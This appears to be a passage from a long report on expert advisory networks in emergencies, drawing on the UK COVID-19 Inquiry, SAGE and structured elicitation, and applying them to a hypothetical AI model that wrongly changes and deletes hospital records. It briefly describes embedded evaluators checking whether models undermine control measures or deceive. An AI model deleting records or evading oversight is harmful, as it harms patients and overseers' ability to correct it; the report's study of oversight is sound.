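SAGE has no permanent members. In January 2020 Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, drew up the first list of experts with the committee's secretariat. They chose people from the most relevant fields, including some who had worked on earlier emergencies such as Ebola. Vallance told the Inquiry there was a tendency to appoint experts who were already "known", and that this put diversity at risk. Over the next two years more than 350 scientists contributed to SAGE's work.

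Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, thought that people from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the modelling group, and that this made its advice less robust. Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired the group of behavioural scientists, said that nobody had time for a systematic search for experts in the early stages. Only people who could get away from their jobs and families could contribute much. Scotland also recruited its group through existing contacts, and ended up with no specialist in health economics or ethics.

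Calling people you know is a sensible way to start when you have two days. The editors of *Eurosurveillance* did much the same, and their small pool worked. But people who know one another often use the same methods and may overlook the same things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Passing two screening stages is also weaker evidence than it seems if both stages are prone to the same mistakes.

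Whitty argued that if SAGE had included every possible group, it would have become "impossibly large" and its members would have had less chance to challenge the science. Hallett accepted this but still wanted a better balance of disciplines, backgrounds and experience among those present.

### The register and the government's reply

Hallett's third recommendation is that the Government Office for Science, which supports the chief scientific adviser, should keep a register of experts from all four nations and refresh it regularly through open calls for applications. The register would cover many kinds of emergency, and organisers could use it to find people to chair sub-groups and to replace the first advisers when they tire. Hallett suggested annual meetings as one way for experts in different fields to get to know one another before they have to work together.

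The UK Government (2026) replied in March that the Office already had a register for SAGE. It promised to revise during 2026 how it selects experts, to draw on a wider range of institutions and backgrounds, and to have more contact with experts between emergencies. But it described open calls only as a longer-term ambition, and said it would explore options ranging from a call covering every risk to narrow calls for missing skills. It was concerned about the number of applicants, the work of assessing them and ending up with a list too large to use in a crisis.

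An open call in ordinary times seems manageable, though the concern about numbers is reasonable. If 2,000 people applied, about as many as joined the publishers' pool, and an official spent twenty minutes on each application, the work would take about 670 hours, or roughly four months for one person, and nobody would be waiting for the result. In an emergency, many of the same people would offer to help anyway, and somebody would have to assess them quickly. A long list is also easy enough to use if officials can search it by skill.

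The government's other warning, that no register could cover every possible emergency, is harder to answer. It said the Office would therefore also keep quicker ways of finding people. A register might contain experts on epidemics, power grids and cyberattacks but nobody who has studied what determines which tool a language model uses. The Office could ask everyone on the list whom they would call about related subjects. That would find people quickly but bring back some of the reliance on personal contacts that the register was meant to reduce.

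### Pay, employers and abuse

Most of the British advisers worked long hours without pay. Michael Gravenor of Swansea University told the Inquiry that his team worked unpaid until August 2021 modelling the epidemic for the Welsh Government, and that this would not be feasible in another pandemic. Northern Ireland's health department relied on universities and other employers to lend it staff. Hallett concluded that depending on the goodwill of experts and their employers was unfair and unsustainable.

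Some advisers also faced abuse and violence. Two men assaulted Whitty in a London park, and he had police protection for nine months. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of his deputies, said people had threatened to cut his family's throats. Devi Sridhar, who advised the Scottish Government without pay and received death threats, told the Inquiry she did not know whether she would serve on such a group again. An engineer who advises switching off a system that banks and hospitals depend on could face similar abuse.

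Hallett therefore asks, in her fifth recommendation, for standard terms of appointment. These would set out the adviser's role and likely hours, provide payment when the work takes advisers away from their main job, and offer support services and security advice. The UK Government answered that SAGE's advisers already receive guidance on their role, the media, wellbeing services and security. It will update the terms by 2027.

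The government promised less on pay than Hallett had asked for. It will write guidance on when universities, other institutions and companies may receive compensation if their staff spend a lot of time on SAGE during an extended emergency. Any scheme must be transparent and protect SAGE's independence. An AI emergency that lasts a week might not count as extended. A salaried professor could probably manage without compensation, but a self-employed engineer would lose a week's income, and a hospital that lent its only records specialist would have to find a replacement.

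### Whether standing groups did better

Two of the British expert groups existed before the pandemic. NERVTAG advised the health department on new respiratory viruses, and SPI-M advised it on modelling infectious diseases. Hallett found that both did vital work and cooperated well. Under the department's protocol, NERVTAG was to stand down in an emergency, but officials decided they needed its expertise and kept it going.

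Newer groups had to build their links while they worked. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modellers, described their links with the behavioural scientists as "non-existent initially". The Welsh Government set up a technical advisory cell on 27 February 2020, and the wider expert group it served was working by the end of March. Rob Orford, who chaired both, thought Wales might have reacted differently in January if it had already had such a body. Northern Ireland had no group of its own until 27 April, five weeks after the national lockdown began. The adviser who set it up had been ill from 12 February to 23 March, and nobody else had set one up. Michael McBride, Northern Ireland's chief medical officer, said small jurisdictions can have too many "single critical points of failure".

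Even an out-of-date contact list caused a delay. SAGE first met on 22 January, and the invitation for Wales went to a chief scientific adviser whose job did not cover health. He did not attend, and nobody from the Welsh Government attended until Orford joined on 11 February. Orford had questioned this arrangement in August 2019.

In the United States, RADx Tech could start quickly because it used an existing network of centres for point-of-care tests, which give results at the bedside or in a clinic. The National Institutes of Health had funded this network since 2007. Fast Grants also started quickly without such a network, using only its founders' contacts. But it funded other people's research, which takes less organisation than developing tests.

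Some researchers had prepared studies in advance, as well as groups of experts. Years earlier, ISARIC, an international network of outbreak researchers, had written a protocol for collecting data on patients with any new infection, and a British ethics committee had already approved it. The British team activated it in January 2020, before the country had a confirmed case, and by 19 April had enrolled more than 20,000 hospital patients. REMAP-CAP, a platform trial of pneumonia treatments running since 2016, included a plan for a pandemic and enrolled its first COVID-19 patient in early March.

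RECOVERY had no protocol prepared in advance. Its organisers wrote one in March 2020, enrolled their first patient nine days later and still found out whether steroids worked before the REMAP-CAP team did. RECOVERY was simpler than REMAP-CAP and recruited many more patients, partly because the health service already employed research nurses in its hospitals. Trained staff already in place may therefore be more useful than a finished plan.

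None of these comparisons is controlled. The prepared groups also differed from the others in money, experience and the difficulty of their work, so the effect of preparation can't be isolated. Witnesses who told the Inquiry that an earlier start would have helped were also judging their own performance. Preparation alone wasn't enough, because Britain had both NERVTAG and SPI-M, and its government has since acknowledged Hallett's finding that it responded too slowly in 2020. An earlier Inquiry report found that the country had prepared mainly for influenza. A standing group on AI could likewise spend years practising for cyberattacks and then face a model that causes harm without any attacker.

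Networks also weaken when people stop using them. British modellers, clinicians and behavioural experts worked together on COVID-19 for two years, but one witness said they were "somewhat siloed" again during the 2022 mpox outbreak. Hallett suggested that the groups share members and papers to keep in touch.

### Networks in three earlier crises

Wilkinson and colleagues looked at the same question across the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry attack and COVID-19. In the financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries already had legal powers, expert staff and ways to reach one another, so they could quickly put money into failing banks. Governments later strengthened existing bodies such as the G20. In the pandemic, the World Health Organization could declare an emergency but could not enforce a common response, so countries responded in different ways.

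WannaCry falls between these two cases. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new, and private firms led the first response, but the centre's technical reputation still allowed it to coordinate the work. People in government and industry shared information through informal contacts, which was fast but left out hospitals without them.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a response works best when it can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. Their cases support this only loosely. The financial crisis also had causes that experts understood fairly well, and it hurt all the major economies at once, which gave them a shared reason to cooperate. The World Health Organization existed long before COVID-19, so having an institution in place did not guarantee a good response. The study is also mainly about which crises lead to lasting international rules, which can happen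 even if the technical advice during the crisis was poor.

The financial crisis also shows a drawback of relying on existing networks. Developing countries suffered from the crisis but had little say in the new rules, because richer countries dominated the institutions that wrote them. If only an AI developer's largest customers and a few governments can contact it directly, a small hospital may have to accept a fix that its staff had no chance to comment on.

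### A reserve of volunteers

Experts can also prepare without government involvement. Epidemic Forecasting, a volunteer research group, formed in 2020, mostly from people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited time and money. Its members advised legislators and international bodies and published in leading journals. Jan Kulveit, who founded it, and Gavin Leech described what they had learned in *Case for emergency response teams* (2022).

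The group was often short of project managers, especially ones who also understood research. It worked only because its core members already knew one another from earlier programmes. Kulveit and Leech thought it would have done much better if those members had trained together, because they would then have settled their differences over management and commitment before the pandemic.

They considered a permanent team but feared the best people would not want to sit idle between emergencies. Instead they proposed a reserve of 30 to 50 people, each at least 90% likely to be able to switch to emergency work at two days' notice. A dormant organisation would already have legal status, some money, managers on call and somebody watching for trouble. The reservists would practise together once a year for one or two weeks. A longer private list would name people willing to help with particular subjects.

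Suppose an emergency needs twelve different specialists and the reserve has one of each. Even if each has a 90% chance of being available, independently of the others, the chance of getting all twelve is only 28%. With two people for each speciality, the chance of covering every speciality rises to 89%. It would be lower if the two people in a speciality worked for the same employer and that employer needed them.

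By October 2022 the organisers had some funding, a board and 50 candidate reservists. One commenter on the proposal thought nobody had a good idea of what such a team would do about AI. In the case of the faulty model, the team could at least do the ten-minute reads so the developer's engineers could look for the fault. The evidence that Epidemic Forecasting itself made a difference comes from its own members, so it is weaker than the Inquiry's evidence on the British groups.

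### Evaluators inside AI companies

Reservists could read proposals but not the model's logs, which until recently hardly anyone outside a developer could see. In an earlier review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, the non-profit evaluator METR depended on what Anthropic chose to provide. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

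In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why an evaluator would want this. Testing a finished model just before release can't reveal harm that arises during training or internal use, and it misses weaknesses in the company's own monitoring. Apollo Research sells such evaluations, but the argument is sound.

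The table compares these evaluators with the public bodies that could advise in an AI emergency.

| Network | Who is in it | What they can see | Use in an emergency | Who can hold back their findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff | Much of what an employee can see | Already on site, and can report incidents | Anthropic, through narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's assessors | Staff of Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | Material within an agreed scope | On site while their pilot lasts | OpenAI, which can redact confidential material and ask for delays |
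| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 independent experts | What the European Commission obtains for them | Can alert the Commission to a dangerous model | Members have a duty of confidentiality, and the Commission decides whether to act |
| National AI institutes | Government researchers | Mostly what developers agree to share | Their government can ask them for help | Their government, and the terms of their agreements with developers |
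| International network of AI institutes | Institutes or equivalent bodies from several countries and the EU | What members share with one another | Members can consult one another | Each member government |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. The six METR staff have company equipment and a workspace and can use internal tools, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also stressed. If Anthropic blamed a customer for a fault, evaluators with the right access could check the company's evidence against their own sample of the logs.

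OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. The team will look at training, testing and internal use, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The non-profit Transluce has six weeks to assess how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, as it explained in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The other two assessors are METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

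NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, though he praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. He thought the pilot might satisfy the White House Accord, in which AI companies made the weaker promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

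The narrow scope would matter in an emergency. When the model starts deleting records, Transluce's staff might be in the building but allowed to look only at OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI could widen their access that day, but someone would have to approve it, probably while also handling the emergency. It would be easier to agree beforehand on what the assessors could see. Apollo Research did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so the public could at least learn if OpenAI refused it something important.

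Delaying an evaluator's report can suppress it as effectively as a veto. A two-week delay may be reasonable for a report on training methods, but in an emergency that lasts one week, the report would come too late. Some diagnoses are also too dangerous to publish straight away. Developers could deal with both problems by letting evaluators report privately to a national AI institute at once, without the developer's approval.

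Six people could not read 5,000 proposals, and trying to would waste their access. They would be more useful for checking the developer's evidence on the few proposals that remain after screening.

### Public panels and institutes

Evaluators need permission from the companies they examine, whereas the EU's scientific panel has a basis in law. Under the AI Act, its members must be independent of AI developers and declare their interests publicly. If they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send a formal alert to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information for it. However, each step takes time, and the panel's members have no access of their own to a developer's logs.

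National AI institutes have more direct experience of the models. OpenAI reported in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the American and British institutes and had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the release candidates. In an emergency, institute staff who had tested a model before release would already know something about how it behaves, but not necessarily about later updates or a particular hospital's settings.

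Wilkinson and colleagues want the institutes to have a crisis mandate, with funding and a trigger that governments define beforehand, subject to democratic control. Such a trigger would also help with access. If an agreement requires that an institute receive logs within six hours of a serious incident, nobody has to negotiate for them while the harm continues.

The international network of institutes began in 2024 with members from nine countries and the EU. Several institutes have tested the same models together through the network. It cannot order a developer to do anything, but joint testing gives staff in different countries practice at working together, practice that Epidemic Forecasting's founders wished they had had. If the faulty model harmed hospitals in three countries, these people could compare cases without first finding one another.

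### Conflicts of interest

The people who know a model best usually work for the company that made it, used to work there or receive money from it. Excluding all of them would leave an emergency team with independent advisers who don't know enough. Anthropic's rules for evaluators exclude anyone who owns shares in the company they are evaluating, and OpenAI's arrangements include disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods". Such rules may keep out an engineer who left last month and knows how the failing component works.

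Paying an evaluator creates a conflict of interest even if the evaluator owns no shares in the company it examines. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it could lose business if customers stopped trusting a leading model. Anthropic acknowledges that independent evaluation has no settled funding system and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Paying evaluators through a public body would make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

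Friendships can create conflicts of interest as serious as financial ones. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that many METR staff could not work on Anthropic if they had to follow the rules for financial auditors, who may not audit people they have lived with or dated. He also argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. A month later, Anthropic announced that it would have no veto over METR's reports, but the concern about access remains because the company still grants it.

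An adviser's job can also create a conflict of interest. In Northern Ireland, McBride advised ministers on the pandemic while helping to run the health department and overseeing parts of its response. He told the Inquiry that it almost seemed as if he was trying to "wear two hats". Hallett found it hard to see how his advice could be free of the department's interests and recommended making the post independent. Embedded evaluators could face the same conflict. If METR's staff helped Anthropic choose a fix, they would be poorly placed to judge afterwards whether the fix was a good choice.

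There are three common ways to deal with conflicts of interest. Disclosure is the fastest, since an adviser can declare an interest in a minute, but it may do little good. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the exaggeration.

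Recusal keeps people with a conflict of interest out of a decision, which can also mean losing what they know. In 2006 Peter Lurie and colleagues studied committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on medicines. Excluding the members with conflicts would have made the votes slightly less favourable to the drugs but would not have changed any of the outcomes. That suggests recusal sometimes does little harm and makes little difference, though in an AI emergency there may be far fewer qualified people to replace those who step aside.

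A mixed panel keeps the conflicted experts and adds people with different interests. For the faulty model, it might include the developer's engineer, an engineer from a rival company, a hospital's records specialist and a researcher from an AI institute. The rival's engineer would have good reason to question the developer's account, but might also favour the explanation that most damages the developer. The panel therefore works only if somebody neutral can check the facts, because otherwise its members are likely to side with their employers.

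An emergency team could combine these methods. The developer's engineers would explain the model and answer questions, then leave before the panel ranks the fixes. Like RADx Tech's deep-dive teams, they would have no vote. The rival could suggest tests but not rank the results, and the institute's researcher would draw the sample of logs. If the only person who understands hospital permissions works for the developer, the panel should still listen to them, then have someone else try their suggestion on a copy of the hospital's system.

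## How advisory groups turn expert views into advice

A minister can't use twenty conflicting expert opinions. Somebody has to ask the experts a clear question, write down what they think and how sure they are, and take the answer to the people who decide. SAGE, which met 105 times on COVID-19, left an unusually full record of how a group does this under pressure.

### The two-metre rule, from question to decision

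In June 2020 the British government was deciding whether people still had to keep two metres apart, a distance at which many businesses struggled to make money.

Questions for SAGE came mainly from the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the government. At first the unit that ran COBR, the meeting where ministers direct the response to an emergency, sent them, and from May 2020 a Covid-19 Taskforce did. A subgroup usually did the detailed work. One subgroup, the Environmental and Modelling Group, studied how the virus spreads through air and buildings, and its chair, Catherine Noakes, is an environmental engineer. SAGE considered the group's *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and Mitigating Measures* (2020) on 4 June.

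Scientists from universities and government attended SAGE as participants and debated the evidence. Officials from ministries, including the Treasury, and from the prime minister's office attended as observers. They could ask a question or clear up a point, and they reported back to their departments. This kept the debate small while letting officials hear how strong the evidence was.

*Second Witness Statement of Sir Patrick Vallance* (2023) quotes SAGE's conclusion that standing one metre apart carried two to ten times the risk of standing two metres apart, with significant uncertainty. SAGE still advised two metres where possible, but said this was not an absolute rule because the risk changes gradually with distance. It added that other precautions could help when people had to be closer.

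Vallance and Whitty, who chaired SAGE together, took its advice to ministers. They often went straight from a SAGE meeting to COBR and briefed ministers in person before the minutes were available. On 23 June Boris Johnson, the prime minister, announced that people could stand one metre apart if they took other precautions. A government review published three days later cited both the scientific evidence and the "severe economic costs" of staying at two metres. Vallance remembers people arguing the economic case forcefully.

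Ministers therefore accepted more risk than SAGE had advised, but they knew roughly how much more and had a list of ways to reduce the risk. The scientists did not need to estimate the cost of closing restaurants.

That decision came 19 days after SAGE's advice, but the group could work faster. On 18 June the Cabinet Office asked which restrictions would slow infections most if the government had to bring some back. A few members of the modelling subgroup, SPI-M-O, worked on the answer, and the subgroup's chairs approved it. SPI-M-O's *Comments on social distancing measures, 22 June 2020* (2020) was ready for SAGE's meeting on 23 June, five days after the question.

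### How SAGE wrote a consensus

SAGE's formal advice was its minutes, which a secretariat drafted and the two chairs approved. A review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic had recommended a single, rounded statement of scientific advice, so that ministers would not have to choose between experts.

Vallance thinks the word "consensus" misled people into imagining a compromise. If the possible answers to a question ran from A to F, he writes, the minutes would explain why the group thought A or B more likely than E or F, and how confident it was. In September 2020, for example, SAGE had high confidence that infections were rising across the country, but only moderate confidence that they were rising faster than its latest estimate, which did not yet fully reflect the reopening of schools.

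The Government Office for Science, which ran the secretariat and was defending its own record, says that when one estimate differed from the rest, the modellers first asked whether it came from different data or assumptions. If it still seemed sound, they kept it and lowered their confidence in the group's result. This is a good way to treat disagreement about a number, because a wider range gives the minister useful information.

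It works less well when experts disagree about what is happening. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh who took part in the modelling, told the Inquiry that the minutes gave too little weight to minority views, which narrowed the options ministers saw. Whitty acknowledged the weakness but pointed out that he and Vallance described the range of opinion when briefing ministers, and that observers heard the whole debate. Hallett noted that a spoken briefing helps only those who are present or see a record of it, and that observers may not have felt able to challenge the minutes.

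Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, gave the best argument for a single view. A prime minister who hears several conflicting opinions will ask which one to believe, and the decision will then rest on one person's answer. Reaching a consensus was also quick, taking at most two days by one chair's estimate. Hallett concluded that on balance the method worked. She did not want the minutes to record every opinion, but she did want them to state the group's confidence and explain the causes of uncertainty. SAGE had stated its confidence only occasionally, and Whitty agreed that it should have done so from the beginning. Hallett also suggested giving ministers a menu of options.

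A dissenting view is worth reporting if it would change the decision. Suppose five engineers think that restoring the faulty model's previous version will stop most of the harm, and a sixth thinks it will delete the backup records. "Moderate confidence that restoring the version will help" would be a fair summary of the six opinions, but it would omit the risk to the records, which is what the minister most needs to know. The advice should give the sixth engineer's view in a sentence, with the reason for it and the quickest way to check it.

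### Unclear questions and an unclear route

Hallett found that SAGE gave high-quality advice throughout the pandemic and needed no fundamental change. Many of the faults she identified were in how the rest of government used SAGE. Others, including a narrow choice of experts and weak links between subgroups, came partly from building the network in a hurry.

Officials often asked poor questions, some of them too detailed for the evidence. They asked SPI-M-O to model many slightly different policies, and sometimes revised the request within days because the policy had changed. Other questions were so vague that the scientists lost time finding out what the officials wanted. Departments also sent requests directly to the subgroups, and Noakes recalled requests with "almost impossible timescales". Whitty thought it would have helped to set up a central clearing house early, with senior scientists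 and officials sorting the requests. An emergency team may therefore need to triage the questions it sends to experts as well as the proposals it receives.

By 2025 the modelling group had a similar arrangement. According to its terms of reference (SPI-M, 2025), the secretariat coordinates requests, and the two chairs, one from government and one academic, decide which to accept and jointly approve the results.

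The scientists did not always know what the government was trying to achieve either. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, told the Inquiry that his group was slow to model lockdowns in detail in early March 2020 because he was not sure such radical measures were politically acceptable. Ministers then imposed a lockdown on 23 March with less analysis than they could have had. Something similar could happen with the faulty model if engineers assume nobody would switch off a bank's payments, and so never work out what would follow. The minister should tell the engineers which options are open, and the engineers should ask about any they have ruled out themselves.

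It also became less clear how scientific advice reached ministers. COBR's supporting unit seemed to Vallance to become overwhelmed, and in mid-March the government moved much of the work to four new ministerial groups. He and Whitty still briefed the prime minister, but the route to the new groups was less clear until May. Two committees and the Taskforce then replaced the groups, and the questions improved. Vallance wants any future structure to have a "single consistent docking point" for SAGE.

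The scientists seldom got a reply to their advice. James Rubin, who chaired the behavioural scientists, said that it often seemed to vanish into "a black hole". Vallance and Whitty deliberately kept ministers' private discussions from the scientists. This protected them from political pressure but left them unable to tell whether their work had been useful or even understood. Hallett recommended that officials give regular feedback. It could be as short as "we used your estimate but chose another fix because the hospitals have no paper forms".

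Sometimes the government did not ask its advisers at all. In July 2020 it announced Eat Out to Help Out, which paid part of people's restaurant bills, without consulting SAGE or Vallance. Vallance called the scheme's contribution to rising infections entirely predictable.

Ministers and journalists also often mistook modellers' scenarios for forecasts. A scenario describes what would happen under a particular condition, such as nobody changing their behaviour. The government used draft worst-case scenarios to help justify the second lockdown in autumn 2020, and when events turned out differently, newspapers and politicians blamed the modellers. An engineer who estimates how many records the faulty model could delete if everyone left it running should put that condition in the same sentence as the number.

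SAGE's chair can call a precautionary meeting before anyone has declared an emergency, as Vallance did on 22 January 2020. This power would suit an AI emergency well. *Precautionary-SAGE* (2024) records another such meeting, about bird flu in American livestock. It notes that a full SAGE need not follow, so calling a precautionary meeting commits the government to very little.

### Short letters from the US National Academies

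The US National Academies, private bodies that advise the government on science, are known for long reports that take a year or more. During the COVID-19 pandemic they also wrote "rapid expert consultations". An official sent a specific question, a few experts drafted a letter of several pages, other experts reviewed it, and the Academies published it.

The White House science office had tried something similar on 3 February 2020, when it asked the Academies what data would help establish where the virus came from. They replied three days later. In March they formed a standing committee on emerging infections to answer such questions regularly, led by Harvey Fineberg, a former president of the Institute of Medicine. On 15 March the committee sent a letter on how long the virus survives on surfaces and how long people take to fall ill. The committee was new that month, so the answer took about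 two weeks at most. It sent an update twelve days later.

SAGE considered many questions at each meeting and had officials in the room, so it could follow a changing situation. The American committee answered one question at a time, by letter, for an official who was elsewhere. A letter works better for a narrow factual question, such as whether an AI model without permission to edit records can still change them through another tool. It works less well for choosing between fixes, because the experts would need to discuss costs with the ministry. A letter also depends on someone asking the right question, and the experts who write it may not learn what happened next.

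On 1 April, asked whether ordinary conversation could spread the virus, the committee replied that research was limited but that the available results were consistent with people releasing the virus into the air by normal breathing. Four days earlier, the World Health Organization had told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne.

### The dispute over airborne spread

Everybody agreed that an infected person's coughs and sneezes could spread the virus to people nearby. The dispute was about much smaller particles, called aerosols, which people release when they breathe and talk. These can float for minutes or hours and build up in a closed room. If they caused much of the spread, keeping one or two metres apart would not be enough indoors, and opening windows would matter more than wiping tables.

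Lidia Morawska, a physicist who studies aerosols, and 35 other scientists raised the risk of airborne spread with the WHO at the start of April 2020. They had evidence from physics and from outbreaks. At a choir rehearsal in Washington State on 10 March, for example, one singer with symptoms appeared to have infected 52 of the other 60 people in two and a half hours. Coughs and shared surfaces alone could not easily explain so many infections. In July, Morawska, Donald Milton and 237 other scientists published an appeal for health authorities to recognise airborne spread and recommend better ventilation.

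Official positions changed slowly:

| Date | Body | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2020 | WHO | Told the public it was a "fact" that COVID-19 was not airborne |
| 9 July 2020 | WHO | Could not rule out spread by aerosols in crowded, badly ventilated rooms |
| 5 October 2020 | US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Accepted that airborne spread sometimes happens |
| 30 April 2021 | WHO | Stated that aerosols can carry the virus further than one metre indoors |
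| 7 May 2021 | US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Listed breathing in the virus as one of the main ways people catch it |
| 23 December 2021 | WHO | Used the word "airborne" for ordinary spread between people |

The WHO had reasons for caution. A study of more than 75,000 Chinese cases had not reported airborne spread. Researchers had found the virus's genetic material in hospital air, but this did not prove that the air could infect anyone. Known airborne diseases such as measles also spread much faster than COVID-19 did at first. And when a disease is classed as airborne, hospitals are expected to use close-fitting respirators, which were scarce, and special isolation rooms, which many hospitals did not have.

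Some of the delay came from the word "airborne". Infection-control specialists used it for diseases that spread over long distances, like measles, while Morawska and her colleagues used it for any disease that people caught by breathing in floating particles, even from someone at the same table. Medical guidance also put the boundary between droplets and aerosols at five thousandths of a millimetre, although much larger particles can float. Researchers who later traced this figure concluded that it came from confusing the boundary with the size of particle that reaches deep into the lungs.

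The WHO's advisers on infection control were also mostly clinicians and specialists in hospital hygiene, with little expertise in how air moves. They asked for stronger proof of airborne spread than of droplet spread, which they treated as the default. Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's chief scientist until 2022, later said that, given the evidence it had, the organisation should have accepted airborne spread much earlier.

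SAGE had an engineer in charge of the relevant subgroup and did better on the science. Vallance denies that it neglected aerosols. He writes that it recognised from the outset that the virus could spread by touch, droplets and aerosols, but didn't know how much each contributed, so the subgroup worked on ventilation as well as distance. But ventilation took a long time to become prominent in public advice. The government's slogan in September 2020 was "Hands, Face, Space", and the Inquiry's report shows a version with "Fresh Air" added, dated March 2021.

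Vallance also recalls an eminent professor of respiratory medicine who often emailed him to argue that there was almost no droplet or aerosol spread. SAGE was right not to follow this advice, even though the professor was as well qualified and persistent as the scientists writing to the WHO. A group can't decide which outsiders to believe by their credentials or confidence.

An advisory group can ask what precaution would make sense if the outsider were right. Opening windows costs little, so by the threshold rule it was worth recommending well before airborne spread was proved. Respirators for every nurse needed stronger evidence. The WHO treated the "airborne" label as a single decision, so the cost of respirators delayed its advice about windows. The developer of the faulty model might likewise refuse to call a fault "confirmed" until engineers can reproduce it every time, because confirmation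 would mean a recall, but it could still ask hospitals that day to keep an extra copy of their records.

### Estimates without a consensus

A group can also combine its members' views without asking them to agree. In structured elicitation, experts give numerical estimates separately and a coordinator combines them by a fixed rule. This keeps a senior or talkative member from setting everyone else's answer.

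The IDEA protocol, which Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea and colleagues developed in Australia, has four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first studies the question and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values and a best estimate. A facilitator then shows the group all the answers without names. The experts discuss why the answers differ, check that they understood the question the same way, and share evidence. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these.

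Roger Cooke, a mathematician based in the Netherlands, devised a method that gives more weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty well. The experts also answer test questions to which the organisers know the answers. For each question they give a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5% chance, in their view, that the true answer is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. If an expert is well calibrated, then out of twenty test questions about one true answer should fall below the low value, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high value. Cooke's method scores how closely each expert matches this pattern and how narrow their ranges are, since anyone can capture the true answer by giving a wide enough range. Experts who match the pattern too poorly get no weight.

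Suppose four engineers estimate how many patient records the faulty model will wrongly change in the next day if it stays on.

| Engineer | Private estimate | After discussion | Weight from test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 400 | 0.1 |
| B | 100 | 500 | 0 |
| C | 200 | 600 | 0.3 |
| D | 840 | 900 | 0.6 |
| Group | 300 (average) | 600 (average) | 760 (weighted average) |

In the discussion, D explains that the model also updates records in a nightly batch, which the others had forgotten. They raise their estimates, but not all the way to D's, because some of them doubt that the fault affects the batch. The weighted average is 0.1 × 400 + 0 × 500 + 0.3 × 600 + 0.6 × 900 = 760. This is a simplification, because Cooke's method combines the experts' whole ranges, not just their best estimates. The minister should see those ranges, and also the first-round estimates, because a discussion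 can lead three experts to adopt the fourth's mistake.

Experts do need such correction. In April 2020 Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts to make four predictions about the pandemic, each with a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer. On average 1.8 of the four ranges did, when three should have. The experts still did better than the public.

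Averaging experts' predictions helps, though it doesn't guarantee a good answer. Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich ran 13 surveys of American disease modellers between February and May 2020 and averaged their predictions with equal weights. The average was more consistently accurate than any one expert, but it was rarely the most accurate prediction on a given question.

The evidence for Cooke's weights is more mixed. Cooke, assessing his own method with Abigail Colson, looked at 33 studies and set aside some of the test questions to check the results. On a score combining accuracy and narrowness, the weighted answers beat simple averages in 26 of the 33. Most of the gain came from narrower ranges, and the weighted ranges matched the true answers somewhat less well than the averages did.

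The repliCATS project in Melbourne used a version of IDEA to have groups predict whether published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. In a small validation test, the groups were right about 84% of the time. The project assessed 3,000 claims in 18 months, or between five and six a day. At that rate, 5,000 proposals would take two and a half years, so structured elicitation belongs at the end of the process, when only a few remain.

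A full study by Cooke's method often takes months, mostly spent writing good questions and interviewing the experts. Getting advice can be quicker when the group already exists. Scientists advising on the volcanic eruption in Montserrat began using the method during the crisis in the 1990s. The American modellers answered a new survey about once a week. Four engineers on a call could probably complete both rounds of one question in an hour. An organisation could give the people on its register the test questions during an annual exercise, so that their weights are ready before an emergency. But test questions about old software faults may not show who understands a new one. If nobody has suitable questions, a plain average is safer.

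### Publishing advice and dissent

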